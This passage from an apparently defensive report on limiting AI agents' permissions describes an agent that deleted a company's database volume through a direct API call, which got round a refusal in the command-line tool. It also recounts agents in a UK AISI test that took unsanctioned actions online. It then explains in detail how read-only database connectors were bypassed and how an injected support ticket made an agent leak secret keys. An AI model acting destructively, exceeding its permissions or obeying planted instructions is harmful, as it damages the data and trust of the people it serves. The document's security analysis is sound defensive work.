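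The refusal is also weak because the check is part of a program on the user's computer. Railway does not explain how the command recognises an agent, and a malicious agent could evade detection of the kind that Steele built for AWS. The check also works only if the agent runs that command. The PocketOS agent instead deleted the volume by sending a request straight to the API, where Railway's servers received a valid token and had no way to detect that an agent had sent it.

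In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the refusal prevents mistakes, perhaps many of them, but does not provide protection. An agent trying to delete a file will often try the documented command first and read in the error message that a person has to do this. The refusal has worked if the agent then asks the user, but if it looks for another way to delete the file, only the permissions of its credential can stop it.

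Railway would have to enforce the rule on its servers, and it would need a reliable sign that a request comes from an agent, like the labels on AWS's MCP servers. Railway already lets users grant or revoke OAuth access separately for each connected app, which is part of what it would need. It could refuse destructive operations requested with an app's token and still allow them when the user signs in to the dashboard.

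### Limiting a token and reversing its effects

Railway's main fix made deletion reversible but did not introduce tokens limited to specific operations, which was one of Crane's main demands. Reversible deletion would have let PocketOS restore its data, while a token without delete permission could have prevented the deletion.

A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, and the rental firms would have noticed nothing. With the 48-hour delay, the agent would still have taken the database offline, and the firms would have been without their bookings until someone restored it. That might have taken minutes instead of days, because Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway within ten minutes. A company that closes for the weekend might not notice in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 3 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours run out at 3 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone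 is back at work.

Some actions can't be undone. If an agent with a broad token sends an email or copies customer records to the wrong place, nobody can make the recipient forget the contents. Of the two measures, only limiting the token works in these cases.

But a narrow token does not prevent mistakes within the job itself. An agent with a domain-only token could remove the wrong domain and cut customers off from a working service. An agent that creates and deletes test volumes needs permission to delete, and it may eventually pick the wrong volume. In such cases the company can't withdraw the permission without stopping the work, so it has to make the action reversible. It should also make sure that the agent's credential cannot cancel the waiting period or empty the store of deleted data, since the agent could then make its mistake permanent.

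A practical advantage of reversibility is that the provider can supply it to every customer at once. Railway's change protected customers who had old account tokens in forgotten files, without their having to do anything. Narrower tokens help only customers who find their old tokens, replace them and choose the new scopes well. This is a good reason to add reversibility first, but the old tokens remain just as powerful for every operation that has no waiting period.

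### Network access as a permission

A token determines what an agent can do at a service, while network rules determine which services the agent can reach, so internet access is a permission too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) granted it freely in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 so that agents could download the tools they needed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned online actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by a single model. No agent broke out of its closed-off test machine, since AISI had deliberately allowed the connection. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and warns against generalising, partly because it had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. *Anthropic Says Claude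 Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. AISI instead narrowed access with finer network controls, because it wants its tests to remain realistic.

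## How read-only database connectors are enforced, and how they failed

Companies connect agents to databases so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language instead of writing queries. Many connectors have a read-only mode, which is meant to let the agent read data but not change or delete it. For an agent that only writes reports, this is an obvious precaution against a loss like the one at PocketOS. But between November 2024 and September 2026, researchers found ways around the read-only modes of at least seven connectors.

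A database connector for agents is usually an MCP server with a tool that accepts a query in SQL, the language of most databases. The server logs in to the database and runs the query. The software company VMware points out that the MCP standard covers how an AI application authenticates to the server, but not which queries the server may run. Each connector's developer therefore has to decide how to limit the agent to reading data. The table compares four common ways to do this in PostgreSQL, or Postgres, a widely used free database where accounts are called "roles".

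| Where "read-only" applies | Who enforces it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the query | The connector | Unusual spellings, comments, a second statement, or a command missing from the list |
| The parsed query | The connector | A part of the query that the check skips, or a function with side effects |
| A read-only transaction | Postgres, for as long as the connector keeps the transaction open | A statement that ends the transaction, or a command that acts outside the tables |
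| The role's privileges | Postgres | A role with more privileges than the work needs |

### Checks on the text of a query

The simplest check treats the query as text. SQL queries that read data normally begin with `SELECT`, so a connector can reject anything that begins differently. The security company Akamai found such a check in a server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database. The check covered only the first word, so anyone who could reach the server could query any table.

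ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, combined this check with a list of forbidden strings. Sawicki explains that the tool accepted a request if it began with an allowed word and contained none of the forbidden strings. But the database connection accepted several statements in one request, so a caller could begin with a harmless `SELECT` and add a statement that renamed a table, which the list did not forbid. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, this broke the documented guarantee of a tool with "readonly" in its name.

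Comments can also hide a command from a text check. SQL allows comments in the middle of a statement, and in AWS's connector for MySQL, another common database, such comments let through statements that the check should have blocked. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) describes the read-only mode as a "best-effort safeguard" and says the effective boundary is the permissions of the MySQL user.

A crude text check still catches honest mistakes. An agent that wrongly decides to delete old invoices will probably write a plain delete command, which even a short list of forbidden words would block. But an attacker can keep looking for a command that the list's author forgot. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in lists of prohibitions.

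### Parsers and fixed tools

A parser breaks a query into its grammatical parts, much as the database does before running it. The connector can then count the statements, ignore comments and look up the name of every function. Parsing is much harder to fool than a search for words, but the developer has to make the connector check every part of the query that could contain something dangerous.

Postgres MCP Pro, a popular connector, has a restricted mode that checked function names elsewhere in a query but not after the word `FROM`. That part of a query usually names the tables to read. Postgres also allows a function in place of a table. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), an attacker could use this gap to call a function that reads files from the database server's disk. OSV rates the flaw's severity 9.2 out of 10. The trade publication Forkast advised operators not to rely on restricted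 mode against untrusted queries, and to use a database role that cannot read the server's files.

This attack changed no data, so even a perfect check for database writes would have missed it. A query's safety depends on what its functions do, but a parser only finds their names, so the connector's author still has to decide which functions to trust.

A connector can avoid much of this by not accepting SQL from the agent. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a connector with seven fixed tools, including one for reading records and one for totals. The agent supplies the details, and the server writes the query. Microsoft argues that models are most likely to make subtle errors in complex queries, which are also the ones users most want help with. Fixed tools work well for an agent that looks up overdue invoices, but they will soon limit an analyst who wants to explore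 the data freely.

### The transaction in Anthropic's reference server

In November 2024, Anthropic released a Postgres server as one of its reference implementations, examples that show developers how to build for MCP. The server relied on a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as one unit. At the end, the program either commits the transaction, keeping its changes, or rolls it back, discarding them.

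PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists what Postgres refuses during a read-only transaction, including adding, changing or deleting rows in ordinary tables, creating or removing tables, and granting privileges. According to the manual, this mode "does not prevent all writes to disk". Temporary tables, for example, remain writable.

For each query, Anthropic's server went through four steps:

1. It took a database connection from a pool that all callers shared.
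2. It opened a read-only transaction.
3. It sent the agent's query to Postgres exactly as the agent had written it.
4. It rolled back the transaction and returned the connection to the pool.

If the agent sent a command to delete every table, Postgres rejected it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found a way around this in the third step. The software library that the server used to connect to Postgres accepted several statements in one request, so a request could end the transaction and then delete the tables. Ending the transaction lifted the read-only restriction, so Postgres carried out the deletion. When the server then tried to roll back, Postgres returned only a warning that no transaction was in progress.

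Postgres worked as designed. The fault was that the server's commands and the agent's query went through the same channel with the same authority, so the query could cancel the restriction the server had just set. Datadog Security Labs note that parameterised queries, the usual defence against SQL injection, do not suit a tool meant to run whatever query an agent writes.

An attacker also needs the agent to send the request. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user says the company is preparing to migrate its customer database and asks the bot to run a query exactly as given. A model might refuse, but its judgment is not an access check. An outsider could also deliver the request through prompt injection.

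The website Node.js Security reported the same mistake in a server from the database company Xata, whose developers had also assumed that the library would run only one statement at a time. Xata removed the server's code altogether.

Datadog's patch made the server send each query as a prepared statement. Postgres accepts only one prepared statement per request, so a query can't end the transaction and then run another command. The patch also made the server close the database connection after every query instead of returning it to the pool.

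### A fix that never reached the package

Anthropic released the server on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later through HackerOne, a service for reporting security problems. Datadog found it independently and submitted a report with a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April, Datadog sent the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, and Zed released the fix that day. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May, six months after the first report, and archived the server the same day.

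However, Anthropic did not publish the corrected code as a new release. Developers install the server from npm, a public registry of software packages, where the latest release is still version 0.6.2. The registry tracker ecosyste.ms dates that release to 4 December 2024, a week after the first researcher reported the flaw. In August 2025, Datadog Security Labs counted 21,000 weekly downloads of this version, plus 1,000 of a packaged copy on Docker Hub, another registry.

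Downloads then grew from 100,059 in November 2025 to 312,391 in one month of spring 2026, according to Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*. The spring count is about 70,000 a week, more than three times Datadog's figure. The security company Socket showed a similar count of 63,270 a week. Automated builds can download a package many times, so these figures do not measure how many people use the server or connect it to live data.

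The registry marks the package as deprecated, and the Model Context Protocol website says that archived servers are available only for historical reference, but the installation command still works. Pauly, who sells a competing connector, suggests that many developers follow an old tutorial or a chatbot's advice and never see the warning in the archive. Even Pauly's critical article says that the read-only transaction prevents an agent from deleting a table, which Datadog had disproved the previous August. Someone who chooses a connector by its description can hardly be expected to know that this protection can fail.

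### The AWS Labs flaws of September 2026

AWS publishes its own open-source Postgres server through AWS Labs. In September 2026, AWS disclosed two flaws in the server's read-only mode, both in versions before 1.1.7.

AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), published on 4 September, attributes the flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. An outsider could change data despite the read-only mode by putting crafted SQL into material that a legitimate user later submitted through the server. A separate analysis with the same number in its title, *CVE-2026-85787*, compared the code before and after the fix. The list blocked the command for changing a session's settings but not a built-in function that does the same thing, because the check searched for the command as a whole word and the function's name contains it only as part of a longer word. An attacker could also get some names past the check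 by putting them in quotation marks.

Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a more serious problem. Postgres's copy command can pass data to another program on the database's host machine. An attacker could use it to run operating system commands there while the connector was in its default read-only mode. The vulnerability tracker stack.watch lists the severity as 9.6 out of 10. A read-only transaction would probably not have helped, because Postgres blocks copying data into a table during one but not copying data out.

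The attack worked only if the customer ran its own Postgres server and the connector's role either was a superuser (an account exempt from almost all permission checks) or had a special privilege to run programs. With an ordinary role, the same crafted text would have passed the connector's faulty check, but Postgres would have refused the command.

AWS had published the corrected version on 25 June, ten weeks before it disclosed the first flaw. Customers who updated promptly were safe by September, but the rest had no public warning that the update was important. During those weeks, anyone could compare the two versions and work out what AWS had fixed.

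In both bulletins, AWS calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it". AWS treats the connector's list as a second layer.

### The permissions a reporting agent needs

For a read-only agent, AWS recommends three privileges, which Postgres calls `CONNECT`, `USAGE` and `SELECT`. PostgreSQL's *Privileges* defines them and the others that an administrator can grant. For the invoice agent from the start of the report, the choices would look like this:

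| Permission | Should the agent's role have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `CONNECT` | Yes, for the accounting database | The role needs it to open a session |
| `USAGE` on a schema (a named group of tables) | Yes, for the schema with the invoices | The role needs it to look up tables there |
| `SELECT` | Yes, for the tables or columns that the reports use | It allows reading, and administrators can grant it column by column |
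| `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `TRUNCATE` | No | They add, change or remove data |
| `CREATE` | No | Reports need no new permanent tables |
| `TEMPORARY` | Only if the reports need working tables | It allows tables that last for one session |
| `EXECUTE` | Only for functions that the reports use | A function can do more than read |
| Ownership of a table | No | An owner can delete the table, and can restore any privilege it has given up |
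| Superuser | No | It ignores row-level security and can end other users' sessions |

Granting only the first three is not quite enough, because Postgres gives every role some privileges by default. These include `EXECUTE` on new functions, and `TEMPORARY` and `CONNECT` for each database on the server. An administrator cannot revoke these defaults from the agent's role alone, but has to revoke them from everyone and then grant them again to the roles that need them. Missing a role could break other applications. Functions deserve the most attention, because a function's owner can set it to run with the owner's privileges instead of the caller's. A role that can only read tables may still be able to change them through such a function.

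Postgres also has ready-made roles, but they are too broad for this work. One lets its holder read all data as if it had `SELECT` on every table, according to the PostgreSQL documentation. That saves an administrator from granting access to each new table, but it would also let the invoice agent read salaries. Other roles let their holders access files on the server or run programs, and PostgreSQL's developers intend them for trusted administrators.

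AWS also advises customers to "force read-only transactions at the role level", but this setting only makes new transactions read-only by default. According to PostgreSQL, a session can override the default for any single transaction. The setting would have stopped the simplest attack on Anthropic's server, in which the deletion came directly after the end of the transaction, but an attacker who knew about it could have added one more statement to switch it off. Withholding the privileges needed for the deletion does prevent it, because the role cannot grant them to itself.

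A minimal database role would have prevented most of the damage in these cases, even if the connector's author hadn't anticipated the attack. The tables in Datadog's demonstration would have survived, ProxySQL's caller could not have renamed anything, and Postgres would have blocked attempts to read the server's files or run programs on its host.

The role also protects the database when the agent bypasses the connector. The installation instructions that Socket reproduces put the database address, which often includes the password, in the AI application's settings file. Pauly adds that the server receives the address in a form visible to anyone who can list the machine's running programs. A coding agent on the same machine could find the password and connect to the database directly, avoiding the connector's checks, but the role's privileges would still limit what it could do.

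### How one user can disrupt others through a shared connection

Restricted privileges do not solve every problem Datadog found. The original server kept a pool of open connections because opening a new one for every query takes time. After one caller's query finished, the next caller could receive the same connection, with any settings the first caller had changed.

One of those settings is a time limit on statements. Datadog Security Labs showed that a caller could end the read-only transaction and set the limit to one millisecond. Any later query on that connection that took longer would then fail, even if it came from another user. Postgres lets an ordinary role change this setting for its own session, so a role with only read access could do this.

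The effect lasted until the server discarded the connection, by default after ten seconds without use. On a busy system, other callers might keep the connection in use and prolong the disruption, although callers who received a different connection would not be affected.

Datadog's patch allows only one statement per request, so a caller can no longer end the transaction and then change a setting. It also closes the connection after each query, so no setting can carry over to the next caller, though every query must wait for a new connection. Privileges limit what a role can do to the data, but this problem arises because several users share one session under the same role.

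A caller can also slow the database without changing any settings. Pauly points out that Anthropic's server had no time limit of its own, so a query that waited for an hour would occupy a connection the whole time. The server also had no limit on the number of rows returned. Operators need both limits as well as a minimal role, and should apply them in the connector, because a caller may be able to change a time limit that exists only as a session setting.

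### Read-only by default

Many connectors now follow the principle of fail-safe defaults by starting in read-only mode and making the user turn on writing separately. AWS Labs' Postgres server requires an extra option at startup to allow writes. The DuckDB connector leaves its tool for changing data off by default, according to DuckDB MCP's *Security Guide*.

Cockroach Labs' *CockroachDB's Managed MCP Server* (2026) describes a finer division of permissions. When a user connects an agent through OAuth, a consent screen offers separate read and write permissions. Read permission covers tools for listing databases, inspecting tables and running queries. Write permission adds tools for tasks such as creating tables and inserting rows, but the agent still cannot delete or empty a table through the connector. Because Cockroach Labs runs the server, an agent on the user's laptop cannot alter these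 checks.

Microsoft, by contrast, turns on all seven of its tools by default, including those that create, update and delete records. It relies on the permissions that each customer sets for each role, which can be just as strict. But the short setup example in Microsoft's announcement gives anonymous callers every permission on a table of customers. A developer who copied it would start with an agent that could delete customer records, and no error would alert them.

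With read-only access, users have to make changes themselves. If a clerk asks the invoice agent to correct a wrong due date, the agent can find the invoice, but the clerk has to change the date in the accounting program. This is a minor inconvenience once a week, but a clerk who has to do it twenty times a day will ask for write access, and an administrator may grant it permanently to avoid further requests.

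The startup option in AWS Labs' server changes which queries the connector accepts, but not the database role's permissions. If the role can write, the connector's check is the only protection against writes while the option is off. The agent still can't write with the option on if the role is read-only. A safer arrangement uses two roles with separate credentials. The agent normally works with the reading role, and receives the writing role's credential through just-in-time elevation for a single task. For the due-date correction, the writing role would only need permission to update one column.

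Some providers make read-only access less limiting by giving agents somewhere harmless to write. Databend, a database company, lets an agent create tables in a sandbox for its session while production data stays read-only. This suits an analyst who needs working tables, but it does not help the clerk. The database provider Neon advises customers to connect agents to a development branch, which is a separate copy of the database, and to use anonymised or sample data. An agent there can test a change without affecting customers, but the clerk cannot use it to find out which invoices are overdue today.

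## What read-only access does not prevent: the Supabase demonstration

A read-only role stops an agent from changing a database, but the agent may still pass what it reads to someone who has no right to see it. In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated such a leak in a simulated attack using Supabase, which hosts Postgres databases for app developers. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) said that there had been no reported case of a customer losing data this way.

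### A support ticket with instructions for the agent

The demonstration used a customer support system with one table for tickets and another for messages. According to Tansive, which makes software for running agents, the same database had a table called `integration_tokens` that held secret keys for other services. Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the researchers' account of the attack, which had five steps:

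1. An attacker files a support ticket. Its text is addressed to the coding agent and asks it to read `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, the programming tool that PocketOS also used, to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent fetches the tickets through Supabase's MCP server, and the attacker's text enters the model's context.
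4. The model follows the instructions and reads the table of keys.
5. The agent adds the keys to the ticket, where the attacker can read them like any customer checking for a reply.

The attacker could not have read the keys directly. Apps built on Supabase often depend on row-level security, a set of rules that decide which rows of a table each role may see or change. Postgres applies these rules to every query. For example, the rules might let customers see only the tickets they filed and nothing in the table of keys.

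But the agent connected as `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security. The rules therefore applied to the attacker but not to the agent. Because the agent followed the attacker's instructions, it became a confused deputy.

Supabase objected that its server does not "bypass" row-level security, which Postgres still enforces, and said the server was running at a higher privilege in this case. That is technically correct, since the exemption belongs to the role and not to the server, but the distinction would matter little to a company whose keys had leaked.

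### What each control would have stopped

Supabase offers several ways to limit its MCP server, and a developer can also choose a different database role. The table covers each control separately.

| Control | Effect on the demonstrated attack | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The agent reads the keys but cannot add them to the ticket | The agent sends the keys out through another tool |
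| A role subject to row-level security | The agent cannot read the keys, if the rules hide them from that role | The agent copies other customers' tickets into the attacker's |
| A limit to one project | None, because the tickets and the keys are in the same project | The whole attack |
| Fewer tools | None, as long as the agent can run SQL and write | The whole attack |
| Approval of each call | The developer can refuse to let the agent read or post the keys | The developer approves without reading |

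In read-only mode, Supabase disables tools that make changes and runs queries as a Postgres user that cannot write, so the database itself blocks writes. However, the keys would still enter the model's context, and the attacker would only need another way to get them out.

The right role depends on the job. A developer who reviews tickets needs to see every customer's tickets but not the keys, so the role should not be able to read the table that holds the keys. With write access, the agent could still copy one customer's complaint into another customer's ticket. Preventing that would take something like the rule that David C's post cites, which limits the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The agent would then have to handle each ticket separately, with only that customer's rights, and could not compare tickets from several customers.

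Limiting the server to one project can contain other attacks, though it would not have helped here. Without the limit, Supabase's server can reach every project in the organisation, so a ticket in a small test app might lead the agent to another app's data.

The attack needed only one tool, `execute_sql`, which runs any query the agent writes. Supabase lets customers switch off groups of tools, but switching off the group with this tool would also have prevented the agent from listing the tickets. A tool that could only list tickets would have met the developer's need without giving the agent access to the keys. Removing unneeded tools is still worthwhile. For example, one of Supabase's tools deploys a program to the company's servers, and an attacker could probably use such a program to send data elsewhere.

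### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve each call seems to be the most complete of these controls, because that person sees both the query for the keys and the message that would reveal them. Supabase recommends always keeping approval on and reviewing the details of each call. In its September reply, the company also warned that users will tire of the prompts and that an attacker may push the dangerous part of a call off the screen.

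Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so that number alone is weak evidence of carelessness.

The same article describes a more telling experiment, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but that would not explain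 why they blocked a smaller share as sessions went on.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off, either by bypassing permissions or by telling the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. This supports asking a colleague to approve a whole change, as in the AWS case, but an approved plan protects against a malicious ticket only if the agent can't depart from it.

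Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with the check on. The average success rate was 0.09% with permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the protection seen in that test. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, agrees that the check is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts it could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step in running a project's tests.

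### How an agent that only reads can leak data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- **Private data.** The agent can read something the attacker wants.
- **Untrusted content.** Text or images that the attacker controls can reach the model.
- **A way to communicate out.** The agent can send information to a place where the attacker can see it.

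Supabase's server provided all three by itself. Read-only mode would have removed the means of leaking data, which was writing to the ticket. But "read-only" usually describes what an agent can do to one database, and the agent may have other tools.

Even a tool for opening web pages can send data, because the agent has to send the address of the page it wants. Suppose the invoice agent has a perfectly enforced read-only role in the accounting database and a tool for looking up suppliers' websites. A supplier could add a note to an invoice telling the agent to look up a competitor's bank details, add them to the end of an address on the supplier's site, and open that page. If the agent does this, no database changes, but the supplier can read the bank details in the site's log. Willison adds that loading an image, or showing the user a link to click, can send data out in the same way.

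Researchers have found such leaks in several products. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that a PDF with hidden white text could make an agent in Notion, a program for notes and documents, collect a list of clients and put it into a web search. The search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so the client data went to the attacker's server. Willison also describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a tool that could email its own user without approval. When the user opened such an email, an image in it could reveal private download links to an attacker.

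A more restricted tool may still leak data. Anthropic had limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses from the user or a search, which prevented an attacker from getting the model to build an address containing private data. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. According to Willison, Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way before Anthropic stopped the tool from following such links.

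Willison recommends removing at least one of the three capabilities, and usually finds the ability to send data out the easiest to remove. Few people want an agent that cannot see their data, and most useful work involves text from other people. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026 for people at elevated risk. It limits outbound network requests with fixed rules, which a model that has followed an attacker's instructions cannot override.

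Lockdown Mode does not prevent the injection itself, which can still make an answer wrong. The three-part condition also covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete a database or pay a false invoice if its permissions allow it.

### Connectors that are safe only separately

A company normally reviews connectors one at a time, so it can approve several that each lack one of the three capabilities and still end up with an agent that has all three. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data across systems and take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

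Microsoft does not specify the permissions in its example. Suppose the company sets them up cautiously, as follows:

| Connector | Private data | Text from outsiders | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, reading only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Files, reading only | Yes | No, if only staff can add files | No |
| Tickets, reading only | Some | Yes | No |
| A public code repository, reading and posting | No | Yes | Yes |

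No single connector meets the condition. But an attacker could write instructions in a public bug report telling an agent with both the file and code connectors to read a confidential contract and publish it, and the agent could do so. The person who approved the file connector had no reason to worry about the code repository, which contains nothing secret.

An agent that only reads email and tickets can also leak data once someone adds a tool that can post or browse. Microsoft warns that such additions are often small and that teams seldom revisit the original decision. It recommends tools that analyse all of an agent's permissions together. For data theft, a simple version would be to fill in a table like this one for each agent, and again whenever the agent gains a connector. Willison is less optimistic about leaving this to users, since MCP encourages them to mix tools from different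 sources.

### Permissions combined across agents

Splitting the connectors among several agents does not necessarily solve the problem, because one agent may influence another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for dangerous combinations before a company deploys its agents.

The method arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and departments, teams and individual resources below. It then calculates a distance between any two actions on different resources:

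d = F × 2<sup>−(2D + 1)</sup>

D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is a number between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. In the paper's example, finance and engineering both belong to operations, at depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance between an action in finance and one in engineering is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. For two teams within finance, the distance is about 0.05.

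One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads or if the two can exchange messages. The method records this influence when the agents' permissions span at least a threshold distance that the company chooses. It then adds to each agent's permissions those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

In one part of the example, an agent requests access to a software release and writes evidence to a queue. A second agent reads that evidence and decides whether to grant access. Each agent's permissions look reasonable for its job, but the first can influence the decision on its own request. Parisel's method flags the pair because their permissions reach from finance into engineering.

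The method treats any path of influence as if it gave access to everything at the other end, so it could produce many false alarms. Parisel illustrates it with an invented company and does not test it in a real one. The method would probably not have flagged the agent in the Supabase demonstration, because only one agent was involved and the tickets and keys were in the same database, so the distance between them would be small. A company would need to check separately whether outsiders can write the text that an agent reads.

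### Supabase's reply and the controls it promised

Supabase had tried to make the model ignore malicious text. Its server wrapped query results in warnings not to follow instructions in the data, and its engineers checked that even less capable models resisted the attack. They also experimented with classifiers, models that look for dangerous content. Supabase concluded in its September 2025 reply that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

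Supabase's main advice, like Neon's, was to keep agents off production data and give them a development database or an anonymised copy, where an attacker would find no real keys. That would not have helped the developer in the demonstration, who wanted to see real tickets. Supabase also admits in its reply that many people who build apps with AI have no separate development database and work directly on production.

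The company listed five improvements it planned to make. Its documentation from May 2026 and the server's public code repository from July show uneven progress on them.

| Promised control | State by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Support for running the server on a customer's own systems | Available, with fewer tools and without the current version of OAuth |
| Branches for testing changes | Available on paid plans, still experimental |
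| A server that uses an app's existing permissions and row-level security | A separate server connects an app's own users through its web interface |
| Tokens limited to particular tools and data | Still a future plan for the MCP server |
| A production mode that locks down risky behaviour | Not listed in the documentation or the repository |

The third control addresses the demonstration most directly, because an agent that acts with an ordinary user's permissions cannot read a table hidden from that user. The missing token scopes matter for the main server because Supabase tells customers who register their own OAuth app for that server to grant the app write access to every available scope. Read-only mode and the limit to one project are settings in the server's address, so they restrict an agent that connects through that address but do not narrow the underlying grant.

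Supabase recommends both settings, and its dashboard fills them in. But the basic configuration in the repository has neither, so a developer who copies it gives the agent write access to every project in the organisation.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Supabase also recommended CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to companies that run the whole system, including the model. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed this design in 2025. It keeps malicious text away from the model that decides what to do, instead of trying to make a model recognise such text.

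*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's two models. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the data the tools return. It writes a short program with every step of the task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or a summary. An interpreter runs the program and passes values from one step to the next.

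In the Supabase demonstration, the planning model would have received only the request to list the latest tickets, so its program would have fetched and displayed them. The attacker's text might have distorted a summary, but it could not have added a step that read the keys.

An attacker can still do harm through a step that the program already includes. If the developer asks the agent to answer each ticket with the information the customer wants, an attacker could submit a ticket requesting another customer's address. CaMeL therefore labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which could block a reply to one customer that contains another's address.

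The original evaluation of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL gave much better security on these tasks than filtering the tools or marking untrusted text, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. In later tests, security was similar but the drop was often larger. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL with 15 freely downloadable models, most of them small. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly generated attacks.

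| Evaluation | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, five models in teams of agents | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks completed, on a separate set of tasks |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 models | 16.7% | 0.14% (20 of 13,935) | Tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% of tasks completed with CaMeL |

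The planning model has to write a working program before it sees any data, which is hard for a weak model. In Xu and colleagues' test, 68% of one model's attempts produced no program that could run. Performance drops less with stronger models. It fell by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in that test the design lowered its performance with no measurable benefit. The researchers warn that this result does not show immunity, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in larger tests.

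CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as it did with an undefended agent. In Xu and colleagues' test, the total was more than three times as high, partly because models had to repair faulty programs.

The policies reduce task completion further. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the policy checks halves the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completes. A company that needs protection against misuse of the planned steps should therefore expect to lose more than 21.6 points.

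Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. A program can reveal a secret by skipping a step as well as by running one, but CaMeL labels only the values that change in steps it runs. CaMeL can also retry a program after a policy blocks it, and an attacker could learn a little about a secret from each refusal. Unlike their own design, CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete. Exploiting these gaps requires a more elaborate attack than a ticket with instructions in it, and the gaps do not affect the separation that would have stopped the Supabase attack.

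That separation can fail when one agent delegates to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. Each agent used CaMeL, and the first two followed their programs. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request, and the third agent treated the whole request as trusted. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, after which no attack in their tests succeeded.

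Users of a ready-made agent such as Cursor can't add CaMeL to it, because CaMeL changes how the agent itself works. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL also assumes tools with clear meanings, which an agent that works by clicking on a screen does not have. Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance. For example, a developer looking for the cause of a bug often doesn't know which table to check next until they see the previous result, and a planning model that never sees the results has the same difficulty.

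## Permissions granted to a third-party AI app: the Vercel breach of April 2026

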